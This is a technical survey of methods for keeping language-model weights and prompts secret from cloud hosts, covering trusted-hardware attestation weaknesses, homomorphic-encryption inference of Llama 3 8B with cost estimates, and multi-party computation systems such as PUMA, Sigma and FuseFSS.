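Some attacks on trusted hardware do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's 2021 EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that seed can compute the keys for every firmware version, so an attestation that the machine is up to date can no longer be trusted. The attack was demonstrated only on Milan, but developers whose key services still accept Milan chips should reconsider accepting them.

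Most software flaws are less serious. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one that might let a malicious virtual machine read the memory of Intel's TDX management software one bit at a time. Intel assigned this flaw a public vulnerability identifier (CVE), which it declined to do for WireTap and Battering RAM. A manufacturer can usually fix such flaws with an update, and the developer's key service can then refuse machines that haven't installed it. Refusing every machine vulnerable to a memory probe, by contrast, would rule out most of the protected servers now on sale.

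### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the code but doesn't show where the machine is. According to the Ritual engineer's survey from the first half of 2026, Google published the firmware for its protected virtual machines but did not sign any statement that a particular TDX machine was in its data centres. Someone could therefore run that firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure did provide such a signature, and Google was reportedly working on one.

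Several proposals would close this gap. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses the unique number in every processor. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its processor's number, and the key service checks that the number in the attestation matches. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from his own server can forge almost everything in an attestation except this number, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. The check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

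Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which covers only its own processors. The Ritual engineer wrote that Intel had not yet released the tools for it, but by September 2026 Sakurai described them as available. AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies them. The method in *Proof of Cloud* uses an additional security chip or a software version of one. Sakurai criticises this as slower, at roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, and as another target for attackers.

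For a developer that trusts its host, these checks take little effort and are clearly worth having. They stop an outsider from posing as Amazon or Google with a key extracted from a second-hand server. Chuang and colleagues also mention a stricter version, in which the customer approves individual processors in places known to be secure and only those processors receive secrets.

A dishonest host can pass all of these checks. Sakurai's certificate would correctly show that the machine is in the host's custody, but the host could then open one of its certified servers and attach a probe. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, much as that of *Proof of Cloud* does. The checks still help the developer, because the host can no longer use just any spare server and the forged attestation has to name a certified chip. If that chip requests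 the key when it has no reason to restart, the developer may notice.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, tries to avoid relying on the host's word. Its members inspect machines in person and enter them in a shared registry after a majority vote. The Ritual engineer reported that these visits were the only level of checking in operation and that continuous monitoring was still only planned. An inspection can't show whether someone opened the server afterwards, so a developer that distrusts its host would need someone independent to control access to the server for as long as the server can obtain the weights.

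## Running Llama 3 8B under homomorphic encryption

TEE.fail worked because the host's machine held a secret that only the chip kept the host from reading. Homomorphic encryption keeps the secret off the machine. The data's owner encrypts it and keeps the key, and the host computes on the ciphertext to produce an encrypted answer. The host couldn't read the data even by attaching a probe to its memory. This protection relies on a mathematical problem with no known efficient solution, so it doesn't need a chipmaker's certificate or a guarded building.

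In 2026, several research groups ran Llama 3 8B, an openly available Meta model with eight billion parameters, under homomorphic encryption. They encrypted the user's prompt but left the weights readable by the server.

### Computing on numbers without seeing them

Suppose a developer wants a host to add 7 and 12 without learning either number. She picks two secret random numbers, 58 and 91, adds one to each message and keeps only the last two digits:

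7 + 58 = 65

12 + 91 = 103, which becomes 3

The host adds the two numbers it receives, 65 and 3, to get 68. The developer adds her secret numbers the same way (58 + 91 = 149, which becomes 49) and subtracts 49 from 68 to get 19. The host learns nothing from 65, because any message from 0 to 99 could have produced it.

The host can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. Three times 65 is 195, which becomes 95. The developer subtracts three times 58 (174, which becomes 74) and gets 21, or 3 × 7.

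Multiplying the two ciphertexts together does not work:

(7 + 58) × (12 + 91) = 7 × 12 + 7 × 91 + 58 × 12 + 58 × 91

The two middle terms mix messages with secret numbers, so the developer could remove them only if she already knew the messages.

A fully homomorphic scheme supports both addition and multiplication. In the schemes used for neural networks, a ciphertext has two parts, c₀ and c₁, which satisfy

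c₀ + c₁s = m + e

where s is the secret key, m is the message and e is a small random error, or noise. All arithmetic is modulo a large number q, and each letter except q stands for a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. The noise matters for security, because without it anyone who knew a message could find the key with simple algebra. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives

(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s²

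The host can compute c₀d₀, c₀d₁ + c₁d₀ and c₁d₁ without knowing s, but the new ciphertext has three parts instead of two. A step called relinearisation uses a public helper key to reduce it to two. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation than adding them, and that multiplication and the steps that follow it often dominate the running time.

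### Packed values, noise and substitute functions

Neural networks tolerate small errors, so researchers mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which computes approximately and treats the noise as one more rounding error. CKKS packs many values into each ciphertext, and a single operation acts on all of them. With polynomials of 65,536 coefficients (a "ring dimension" of 65,536), each ciphertext has slots for 32,768 values. To combine values in different slots, the host has to rotate the ciphertext, which is slow, so much of the research is about arranging the values to reduce the number of rotations.

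CKKS stores a decimal as a whole number with a scale. At a scale of 100, it stores 1.5 as 150 and 2.0 as 200. Their product is 30,000 at a scale of 10,000, so the host divides by 100 to get 300, which represents 3.00. Each division uses up part of the modulus q, so a ciphertext starts with a limited number of levels, each of which allows one multiplication. When the levels run out, the host has to restore them with a procedure called bootstrapping, which doesn't decrypt anything but takes much longer than an ordinary operation.

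CKKS can only add and multiply, but a language model also uses exponentials, divisions and square roots. Researchers replace these functions with polynomials, which are accurate only within a chosen range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ fairly well near zero. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, close to the true value of 0.607, but at x = −8 it gives 25 when the true value is 0.0003.

This is a serious problem for softmax, the step that turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, because the scores vary widely. The usual trick is to shrink the scores until the polynomial works and then undo the shrinking with an identity:

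Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ²

If the shrunken scores give proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, one round squares them to 0.36 and 0.16 and divides by their sum, 0.52, which yields 0.69 and 0.31. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores, so a few rounds recover the original softmax. But every round needs more multiplications, including those to evaluate another polynomial for the division.

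### The Llama 3 8B systems of 2026

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, which runs all 32 layers of the model on a single NVIDIA H100. The user's computer splits the prompt into tokens, converts them to lists of numbers and encrypts them. The server computes on the ciphertexts without further help and returns a result that only the user can decrypt.

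Themis gains most of its speed from how it handles the weights. The server can read them, but it must still encode them as polynomials before multiplying them with ciphertexts. When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, an earlier system for a smaller model, to Llama 3, the adapted version needed 425,984 encoded pieces per layer. Preparing them took 28 of the 44 seconds of matrix multiplication in each layer. Themis arranges the data so that it can use each encoded piece several times. This cut the time for a 128-token prompt from 1,651.9 seconds to 366.4, with a peak of 58.9 GiB of GPU memory.

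That comes to about 2.9 seconds per prompt token. This figure covers only prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt together and produces the first token of the answer. The model then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, and Fan and colleagues did not measure that stage.

There is little evidence yet on how accurate Themis is. With the substitute polynomials but no encryption, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short samples. The preprint has the placeholder "XXX" instead of a perplexity figure for the encrypted run. In a separate test, three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token, which suggests that the system works but doesn't show how well it would write a long answer.

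Fan and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source system of its kind for Llama 3, although *HE-Guardrail* (2026) credits an earlier open-source system, MOAI, with running the prefill stage of the same model. Themis is also slower than *TurboFHE*, for which You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for a prompt of 128 private tokens.

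For generating an answer, the most useful figures come from Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*. An ordinary model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Cachemir does the same with encrypted results. On one NVIDIA A100 it needs 1.61 minutes per token, including a small share of the time for the prompt. The researchers estimated this by timing each part of a layer and adding up the parts:

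3.02 seconds per layer × 32 layers ≈ 96.6 seconds

Bootstrapping accounts for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds. The encoded weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the A100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so a complete run might take longer than the sum of the times for its parts. With the substitute functions, the model had the same per-word perplexity as the original on a standard text collection, 8.83.

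Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, later made generation 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than Cachemir. They found that functions such as softmax took more than 70 per cent of generation time. CKKS leaves most of its slots empty when a function has only one input, such as the sum by which softmax divides. ROSETTA moves some of these steps to a different encryption scheme that looks up the answer in a table. If the full gain applied to Cachemir's GPU figure, a token would take about 46 seconds.

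### The cost in dollars

The table converts these times into rental costs at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a round number chosen for illustration. The costs are proportional to this price.

| System | Task | Time | GPUs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Process a 128-token prompt | 366.4 s | One H100 | $0.20 |
| TurboFHE | Process a 128-token prompt | 94.5 s | One H100 | $0.05 |
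| TurboFHE | Process a 128-token prompt | 25.3 s | Eight H100s | $0.11 |
| Cachemir | Generate one token | 96.6 s | One A100 | $0.05 |

At Cachemir's speed, an answer of 500 tokens would take 13.4 hours and cost about $27. RAND's 2024 figure for ordinary inference was less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which makes the same answer cost at most a quarter of a cent:

$26.8 / $0.0025 ≈ 10,700

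On these figures, encryption makes inference roughly ten thousand times as expensive. The comparison is rough because RAND's number covers other models and reflects any savings a provider makes by serving many users at once.

The gap in speed is similar. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, an ordinary B200 took about 4.5 milliseconds per step to generate text with a nine-billion-parameter model, so Cachemir is about 21,000 times slower. This is partly because the B200 is a much newer GPU than the A100. Even so, the slowdown from trusted hardware is far smaller, ranging from nothing measurable to about 40 per cent.

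### Whose secret the encryption protects

Themis protects the prompt, which matters to a patient or a law firm that sends confidential text to a cloud service. Fan and colleagues state that it does not protect the weights, which the server holds in plaintext, so it does not help a developer who worries about the host. This makes sense for Llama 3, because anyone can download the model.

The server also "holds the model weights in plaintext" in *Cerium* (2025), another system that spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs. Theft of the model through its outputs is out of scope for *Cerium*. *Fiona* (2026), which speeds up encrypted inference by restricting the weights to three possible values, also leaves them readable on the server.

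Some papers, including Cachemir and ROSETTA, describe protocols that aim to keep the weights confidential, but only from the user. The server and the user each keep a secret from the other, and the server's secret is the model. This fits a developer running a model on its own machines. When the developer rents the machines, "the server" is both the developer and the hosting company, so a protocol that gives the weights to the server also gives them to the host.

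The clearest account of the limits is *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), which reports running DNAGPT, a model that classifies stretches of DNA, on encrypted input. DNAGPT has about 100 million parameters, one eightieth as many as Llama 3 8B. One input of 103 tokens took 6,683 seconds (1.86 hours) on a single A100-class GPU, which would cost about $3.70 at $2 an hour. The final label matched the unencrypted model's. This was one run on one input, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

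DNAGPT took so long partly because Galanopoulos and colleagues did not want to approximate the difficult functions. Whenever the computation reaches one, the server sends a ciphertext to the owner of the DNA, who decrypts it, computes the function exactly, encrypts the result and sends it back. The run took 10,299 transfers between the two parties, most of them in one direction, because the owner collects all the scores for softmax before returning any results. Both parties were parts of the same program, so the time includes no network delays. The researchers also built a version that runs without the owner's help, but the keys and other data it needed to run several layers in a row did not fit in 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

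This design also exposes the model to the user, who sees the intermediate values at every difficult function and can use them to work out the weights of one short segment at a time with ordinary regression. Galanopoulos and colleagues therefore describe their model confidentiality as "operational rather than cryptographic". The operator keeps the weights on the server, but a determined user could still extract them.

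If the developer held the key instead of the user, this leak would be harmless, because the developer already knows the weights. But the arrangement would hardly be worthwhile, because the key holder's share of the work in the DNAGPT run took 956 seconds of processor time, and a developer could run such a small model on its own processor much faster.

### Encrypting the weights for the host

To hide a model from its host, the developer has to encrypt the weights under its own key before uploading them. The host then runs the model with the weights still encrypted and returns an encrypted result, which the developer decrypts. None of the Llama systems above does this, but their parameters give a fair idea of what it would require.

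Storage is the easiest part to estimate. Take a ring dimension of 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots, and a modulus of 1,500 bits. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so its size is

2 × 65,536 × 1,500 / 8 ≈ 24.6 million bytes, or about 25 megabytes

That is 750 bytes per weight when divided among 32,768 slots, compared with two bytes in the usual 16-bit format. Eight billion weights would fill 6 terabytes, up from 16 gigabytes in plaintext. Just holding them would take 75 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the same rate, DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 1.2 petabytes.

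These numbers are only illustrative, because the modulus varies between systems and shrinks as a ciphertext uses up its levels. The next table applies the same arithmetic to the parameters in two of the papers.

| Parameters | Modulus | Size of a ciphertext | Bytes per weight | Eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,500 bits | 25 MB | 750 | 6.0 TB |
| Cachemir, full modulus | 1,763 bits | 29 MB | 882 | 7.1 TB |
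| Cachemir, four levels left | About 217 bits | 3.6 MB | 109 | 0.9 TB |
| Themis, full modulus | About 2,200 bits | 36 MB | 1,100 | 8.8 TB |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a well-designed system. Cachemir multiplies by most of its weights when the data has four levels left or fewer, so the developer could store encrypted weights with a much smaller modulus. The encrypted weights would still take more than fifty times the space of the plaintext weights. This is consistent with the hundreds of gigabytes that Cachemir already uses for its unencrypted weights, since an encoded plaintext is one polynomial and a ciphertext is two.

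(At a given ring dimension, a longer modulus makes the encryption weaker. The researchers behind Cachemir chose 1,763 bits to meet the usual standard of 128-bit security. The modulus in Themis is well above that, so its security is probably below the standard, and a version that met it would likely run more slowly.)

The extra computation is harder to estimate. In all these systems, the weight matrices involve multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext, which needs no relinearisation. With encrypted weights, these become products of two ciphertexts. The operation counts for DNAGPT show the scale of the change. Each of its blocks multiplies a ciphertext by plaintext weights 159,744 times and multiplies two ciphertexts together 1,506 times. Encrypting the weights would move all of the former into the more expensive category:

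(159,744 + 1,506) / 1,506 ≈ 107

The host would have to do about a hundred times as many of the most time-consuming multiplications. The total time would grow by a smaller factor, because these multiplications are only part of the work and the host can add many of their products together before relinearising once. None of these papers measured this setup on a large language model, but it would certainly be slower than Cachemir's 1.61 minutes per token.

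In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly rejected homomorphic encryption as an impractical way to protect weights, because even a model of about 100 million parameters needed several minutes per pass. Their evidence on speed is now out of date, since TurboFHE runs a model eighty times that size in about a minute and a half. But TurboFHE leaves the weights unencrypted, so it doesn't solve their problem. Zhu, Li and colleagues instead chose ordinary encryption of the stored model file, which doesn't protect the weights while the model runs.

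### Decrypting each token

A model needs its last token to compute the next one, so in the simplest arrangement the host sends an encrypted result to the developer after every token. Llama 3 scores 128,256 possible tokens at each step. These scores fit into four ciphertexts, which total about 3.5 megabytes at the lowest level in Cachemir. The developer decrypts them, picks a token and sends it to the host, which starts on the next one. Those steps take little computing power, but the developer has to keep a secure machine online whenever the model runs.

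The host could instead choose the next token under encryption. *MOAI* (2026) reports that finding the highest score among Llama 3's tokens takes 2.5 seconds of GPU time, which is short compared with the rest of the computation. The host would then also have to look up the chosen token in an encrypted table. The developer could wait to decrypt until the whole answer is finished, but someone with the key must still decrypt it before the user can read it.

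That person need not see the answer. *slytHErin* (Intoci et al., 2023) uses a version of CKKS in which several parties, such as a model's providers, each hold part of the secret key. Together they can convert a ciphertext from their key to someone else's, so a developer could pass an answer to a user without reading it. All of these arrangements still need the developer's cooperation for each answer. Removing that need would require program obfuscation, which aims to let the host run the model alone without learning the weights.

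The decryption service could also give the model away. A dishonest host could send the developer a ciphertext that contains weights instead of scores, and open a customer account to receive the decrypted result. If the service returned every number it decrypted, the host would need only

8,000,000,000 / 32,768 ≈ 244,000

decryptions to obtain the whole model. The developer should therefore return only the chosen token, which carries at most 17 bits of information. At that rate, stealing eight billion 16-bit weights would take more than seven billion requests. *Cerium* points out that homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that the server ran the right computation, so the developer can't rely on the encryption to detect such a request.

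### The leak from approximate results

Even honest results can reveal the key, because of the way CKKS handles noise. Decryption yields m + e, the message plus its error, and CKKS treats this as the answer. The host already has both parts of the ciphertext. If it also learns the exact decrypted value, it can rearrange the equation:

c₁s = (m + e) − c₀

The noise that was supposed to hide the key is now part of a known number, so s is the only unknown. A toy example with single numbers and a modulus of 97 shows how easy it is to find. Suppose the host has c₀ = 28 and c₁ = 20, and learns that the decrypted value is 31. Then 20s must equal 31 − 28 = 3 modulo 97, so s = 5, because 20 × 5 = 100 = 97 + 3. With real polynomials, one ciphertext gives as many equations as the key has coefficients. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack in 2021.

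When the user holds the key and tells nobody the exact result, as in Themis, the leak does little harm. It matters much more when the developer holds the key to the weights and sends results to customers, because the host may be one of those customers. A host that recovered the key could decrypt every weight it stores.

The standard remedy is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds fresh random noise much larger than the error e before releasing a result. This hides almost all information about e. If the new noise is 2³⁰ times as large as e, the result loses about 30 bits of precision, so the whole computation must use larger numbers from the start. Returning only a token also hides most of the error, but does not prove that nothing leaks.

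Galanopoulos and colleagues do not use noise flooding. Their data owner never returns a decrypted value to the server, only a newly encrypted one, and they assume that the server follows the agreed steps. They acknowledge that they cannot determine how much noise would be safe from the small errors they measured, and they leave that question for future work.

### Encrypted training

The developer in these examples still has a plaintext copy of the weights from training. In a 2017 tutorial called *Building Safe A.I.*, machine learning privacy researcher Andrew Trask proposed avoiding this by keeping the weights encrypted throughout training, and he demonstrated the method on a very small network. He argued that it would let people train valuable models on machines they didn't trust. He also thought it could help control a dangerous AI, because whoever held the key could decide whether to decrypt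 the whole network or only individual predictions.

The idea has not become practical for large models. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, because the computer has to work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight. TurboFHE processes a prompt at 94.5 / 128 ≈ 0.74 seconds per token on one H100. A training run on a trillion tokens, which would be small for a modern language model, would then need

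3 × 0.74 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² seconds

or about 70,000 years on one GPU. At $2 an hour, that is about $1.2 billion for a model with only eight billion parameters.

The true figure would be far higher, because this estimate uses a speed that depends on readable weights. Each training update also uses up some of the encrypted weights' levels, so the host would have to refresh them repeatedly by bootstrapping. Eight billion weights fill about 244,000 ciphertexts. You et al. measured 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap on an H100, so refreshing every weight once would take about 77 minutes on one GPU, and a training run involves many thousands of updates.

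### What faster hardware could change

Much of the slowdown comes from running unusual arithmetic on chips designed for something else, so engineers have designed accelerators for homomorphic encryption. You and colleagues cite several from 2022 and 2023, some as custom chips and others for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. These designs speed up basic operations such as bootstrapping. However, the Llama 3 results from 2026 all come from ordinary GPUs, which You and colleagues favour because they are fast, flexible and already on sale.

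Adding GPUs gives a less than proportional speedup. Eight H100s ran TurboFHE's Llama workload only 3.7 times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. Software by You and colleagues selected only one of eight available consumer-grade RTX 4090s for a single bootstrapping operation, because splitting the work would have taken longer.

A custom chip could be much faster than a GPU, but even one that ran Cachemir a hundred times as fast as an A100 would take about a second per token, and the host could still read the weights. If the weights were encrypted, the time needed to read them from memory would also limit the speed, however fast the chip's arithmetic was. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 16 gigabytes of ordinary weights takes about 5 milliseconds. At the same speed, reading 6 terabytes of encrypted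 weights would take 1.8 seconds, and even the compact 0.9-terabyte version would take more than a quarter of a second. The host could process many users' requests together so that they share each read, or divide the weights among many chips, but it would need far more memory than ordinary inference does.

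## PUMA and splitting the weights between several hosts

Homomorphic encryption lets a single host compute on data it can't read, but very slowly. Secure multi-party computation instead divides the data among several hosts, which compute on their pieces jointly. No host ever holds a whole weight, and the arithmetic is much closer to ordinary computer arithmetic. But the hosts have to send each other data throughout the computation, and the developer has to trust them never to combine their pieces.

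### Splitting a weight

Additive secret sharing splits a weight into pieces that add up to it. Suppose the weight is 37 and all calculations keep only the last two digits. The developer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and gives it to the first host. The second host gets 37 − 81 = −44, which becomes 56 when we add 100 to bring it back into range. Together the pieces give 81 + 56 = 137, or 37. Neither host learns anything about the weight from its own piece, because that piece is equally likely for every weight from 0 to 99. Real systems use much larger numbers, often up to 2⁶⁴.

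Addition needs no communication. If the developer splits a second weight, 12, into 30 and 82, each host simply adds its two pieces:

81 + 30 = 111, which becomes 11

56 + 82 = 138, which becomes 38

The results are pieces of 11 + 38 = 49, the sum of 37 and 12. The hosts can also multiply a split number by a number they both know. Multiplying two split numbers is harder:

(x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁

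The first host can compute x₀y₀ and the second x₁y₁, but the middle terms, x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, each need a piece from both hosts. Inference consists largely of such products, because the weights and the values they multiply are both secret.

### One multiplication with a prepared triple

The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses three extra numbers a, b and c, where c = ab. Someone other than the two hosts has to prepare this triple in advance. To multiply x = 5 by y = 7 with the triple 2, 3 and 6, the hosts reveal x − a = 3 and y − b = 4, then compute

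6 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 35

This works because xy = (a + 3)(b + 4) = ab + 3b + 4a + 12. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as xy = c + αb + βa + αβ, where c is ab, α is x − a and β is y − b.

In the real protocol, a and b are random, and the hosts hold only pieces of the three numbers. The table shows the same multiplication done on the pieces, again keeping two digits.

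| Value | First host | Second host | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 43 | 5 |
| y | 18 | 89 | 7 |
| a | 71 | 31 | 2 |
| b | 40 | 63 | 3 |
| c | 95 | 11 | 6 |
| x − a (revealed) | 91 | 12 | 3 |
| y − b (revealed) | 78 | 26 | 4 |
| Piece of xy | 11 | 24 | 35 |

For the last row, each host adds together its piece of c, 3 × its piece of b, and 4 × its piece of a. The first host also adds 3 × 4.

The hosts learn nothing about x from the revealed 3, because neither knows a. But they must not use the triple again. If they later used the same a for x = 9, they would reveal 7, and subtracting 3 from 7 would give them the difference between the two secrets.

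### PUMA's three hosts

In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters, on split data. They believed nobody had done this before with such a large model. Their system, from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses three hosts. The model's owner splits the weights among them and the user splits the prompt, so no host can read either. A developer on rented machines wants this protection, which the homomorphic Llama systems don't provide.

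PUMA splits each number into three pieces and gives each host a different pair. Multiplying two such numbers produces nine terms, and for each term at least one host holds both pieces. The hosts can therefore multiply without a prepared triple. Each host adds up three of the terms, hides the result with a random number and sends it to a neighbour.

The scheme protects the weights from any single host that follows the protocol, even if that host studies everything it sees. But any two hosts have all three pieces between them and can reconstruct the whole model.

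Dong and colleagues report a speed of around five minutes per token. In their tests, generating one token from an eight-token prompt took 200 seconds, and the hosts exchanged 1.8 gigabytes. A second token took another 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of traffic. The output matched that of the ordinary model. Each host was a server with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and a round trip between hosts took 0.1 milliseconds. All three servers came from Alibaba Cloud, which is fine for measuring speed, but in a real deployment this arrangement would give one company every piece of the weights.

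PUMA needs much less storage than homomorphic encryption. Each host keeps two eight-byte pieces of every weight, so LLaMA-7B takes about 112 gigabytes per host. DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take 25.6 terabytes per host, compared with the 1.2 petabytes estimated for homomorphic ciphertexts.

### Sigma's dealer

Two hosts can work much faster if a third party, called a dealer, prepares random material for them in advance and then takes no part in the computation. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) used this arrangement to run the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

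The dealer is most useful for functions that are not simple sums and products. Suppose the hosts need to know whether a secret x between 0 and 3 is at least 2. The answers for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The dealer picks a secret mask, say 3, and the hosts will see only x + 3, counting from 0 again after 3. The dealer rearranges the answers to fit the masked values, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0, and then splits each answer into two random pieces, this time keeping only the last digit:

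| Masked value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First host's table | 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Second host's table | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

If x is 2, the masked value is 5, which becomes 1. The first host looks up 7 and the second looks up 4. These values add up to 11, which becomes 1. So x is at least 2, but neither host can tell this alone.

A full table for 50-bit numbers would have 2⁵⁰ entries. Sigma uses function secret sharing, which compresses the two tables for certain simple functions into short keys. Gupta and colleagues also rewrote complicated functions so that small tables suffice. For GeLU, a function used between the layers of many models, the table has only 2⁸ entries.

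In Sigma's standard setting, one of the two parties is the company that owns the model, so it already knows the weights. A developer that distrusts its hosts could instead act as the dealer, mask the weights itself and rent both machines. The speed should be about the same, because both parties already compute with masked weights. The developer suits the role of dealer because it has no reason to leak its own weights. Users would have to accept that the developer, together with either host, could read their prompts.

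### The fastest results since PUMA

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) sped up Sigma's non-linear functions in *FuseFSS* and compared the two systems on new GPUs. The table gives the time for one pass through the model, which processes the prompt and produces one token. The times for Sigma and FuseFSS exclude the dealer's work.

| System | Model and prompt | Connection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | Local, 0.1 ms round trip | 200 s |
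| Sigma, 2024 | Llama 2 7B, 128 tokens | Local, 9.4 Gbit/s, 0.05 ms | 23 s |
| Sigma, 2024 | Llama 2 13B, 128 tokens | Local, 9.4 Gbit/s, 0.05 ms | 38 s |
| Sigma, on 2026 hardware | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Test machine, two GPUs | 10.9 s |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Test machine, two GPUs | 8.9 s |
| FuseFSS, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 tokens | Test machine, two GPUs | 10.6 s |

Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, although their method also works when the weights are split between the hosts. Sigma's 10.9 seconds is therefore the safer estimate for a developer with a secret model.

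Systems without a dealer are far slower. BumbleBee, a two-party system from 2025 that combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, takes about eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026).

These systems are hard to rank fairly. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 of them and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results. The systems in every other pair differ in their models, hardware, security assumptions or what they count as overhead. The largest model anyone had run with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, the size Sigma reached in 2024. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computing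 per token.

### Why communication takes so long

The hosts can multiply large matrices on GPUs with only one exchange of messages per product. Comparisons, exponentials and divisions need many more exchanges. Softmax in Sigma starts by finding the largest score. For 128 scores, this takes the hosts 127 comparisons in 14 rounds, and each round must finish before the next can start. One pass of Llama 2 7B with a 128-token prompt has 131,072 softmaxes of that length.

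Even multiplication involves a non-linear step. As in CKKS, the hosts store decimals as whole numbers and have to shorten each product. Several earlier systems let each host shorten its own piece, which takes almost no work, but Gupta and colleagues point out that this is now known to be insecure. The secure method requires more communication.

Non-linear functions take up a smaller share of the running time in large models. In Sigma's run of Llama 2 7B, the activation functions, softmax and normalisation took 5.2 of the 23 seconds, so speeding up these functions further will not be enough to make large models fast.

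Distance is a bigger problem for hosts that belong to different companies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 0.05 milliseconds is possible only if the machines are within about five kilometres of each other. Ma and colleagues estimate the time over slower networks as

computing time + 2 × data / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time

For BERT-base, a small model with 110 million parameters, over a connection with 400 megabytes per second and a round trip of 4 milliseconds, this gives

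1.02 + 2 × 0.891 / 0.4 + 1,116 × 0.004 ≈ 9.9 seconds

The published totals fit a count of 1,116 rounds. The same run took 1.15 seconds on the test machine. With a 60-millisecond round trip, typical for hosts on opposite sides of a continent, the rounds alone would take 67 seconds.

Cloud companies also usually charge for data that leaves their network. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, the 12 gigabytes that Sigma's hosts exchange in one pass of Llama 2 7B would cost 60 cents. Renting the two GPUs for that pass would cost less than 3 cents at $2 an hour.

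### What the dealer has to prepare and send

The dealer's material is also large, and the hosts can use it only once. In FuseFSS, one pass with 64 tokens takes 134 gigabytes of it for LLaMA-7B and 160 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B. Sending the 134 gigabytes over a ten-gigabit link takes 107 seconds, while the hosts need only 8.9 seconds to compute with it. If they repeated the whole pass for every token, a 500-token answer from LLaMA-7B would use at least 67 terabytes. They could avoid most of this by keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens, but the answer might still need some 700 gigabytes, since each extra token added about 1.4 gigabytes in these tests.

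The dealer can do this work before the prompt arrives, for example at night. Each host must receive only its own share of the material, because a host that saw both shares could work out the masks. The material therefore needs the same protection as the weights until the hosts have used and deleted it.

Preparing it is also a lot of work for a developer. The preparation for the 64-token pass took 5.1 seconds, whereas an ordinary B200 generates a token with a slightly larger model in about 4.5 milliseconds. A developer with GPUs good enough to act as dealer could run a model of this size on them in far less GPU time. An independent company could act as the dealer instead, but the developer would have to trust that company not to collude with either host.

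### Hosts that follow the rules and hosts that cheat

PUMA, Sigma and FuseFSS all assume that a dishonest host is "semi-honest" (also called honest-but-curious). Such a host may study or copy its pieces, but it follows the protocol.

A "malicious" host may also break the rules. When the hosts multiply 5 by 7, the second host could add 1 to its piece of the result, changing the product to 36 without the first host noticing. By choosing such changes carefully and collecting the answers through a customer account, a host might learn about the weights. This would be much harder through all the layers of a large model, but a semi-honest security proof doesn't rule it out.

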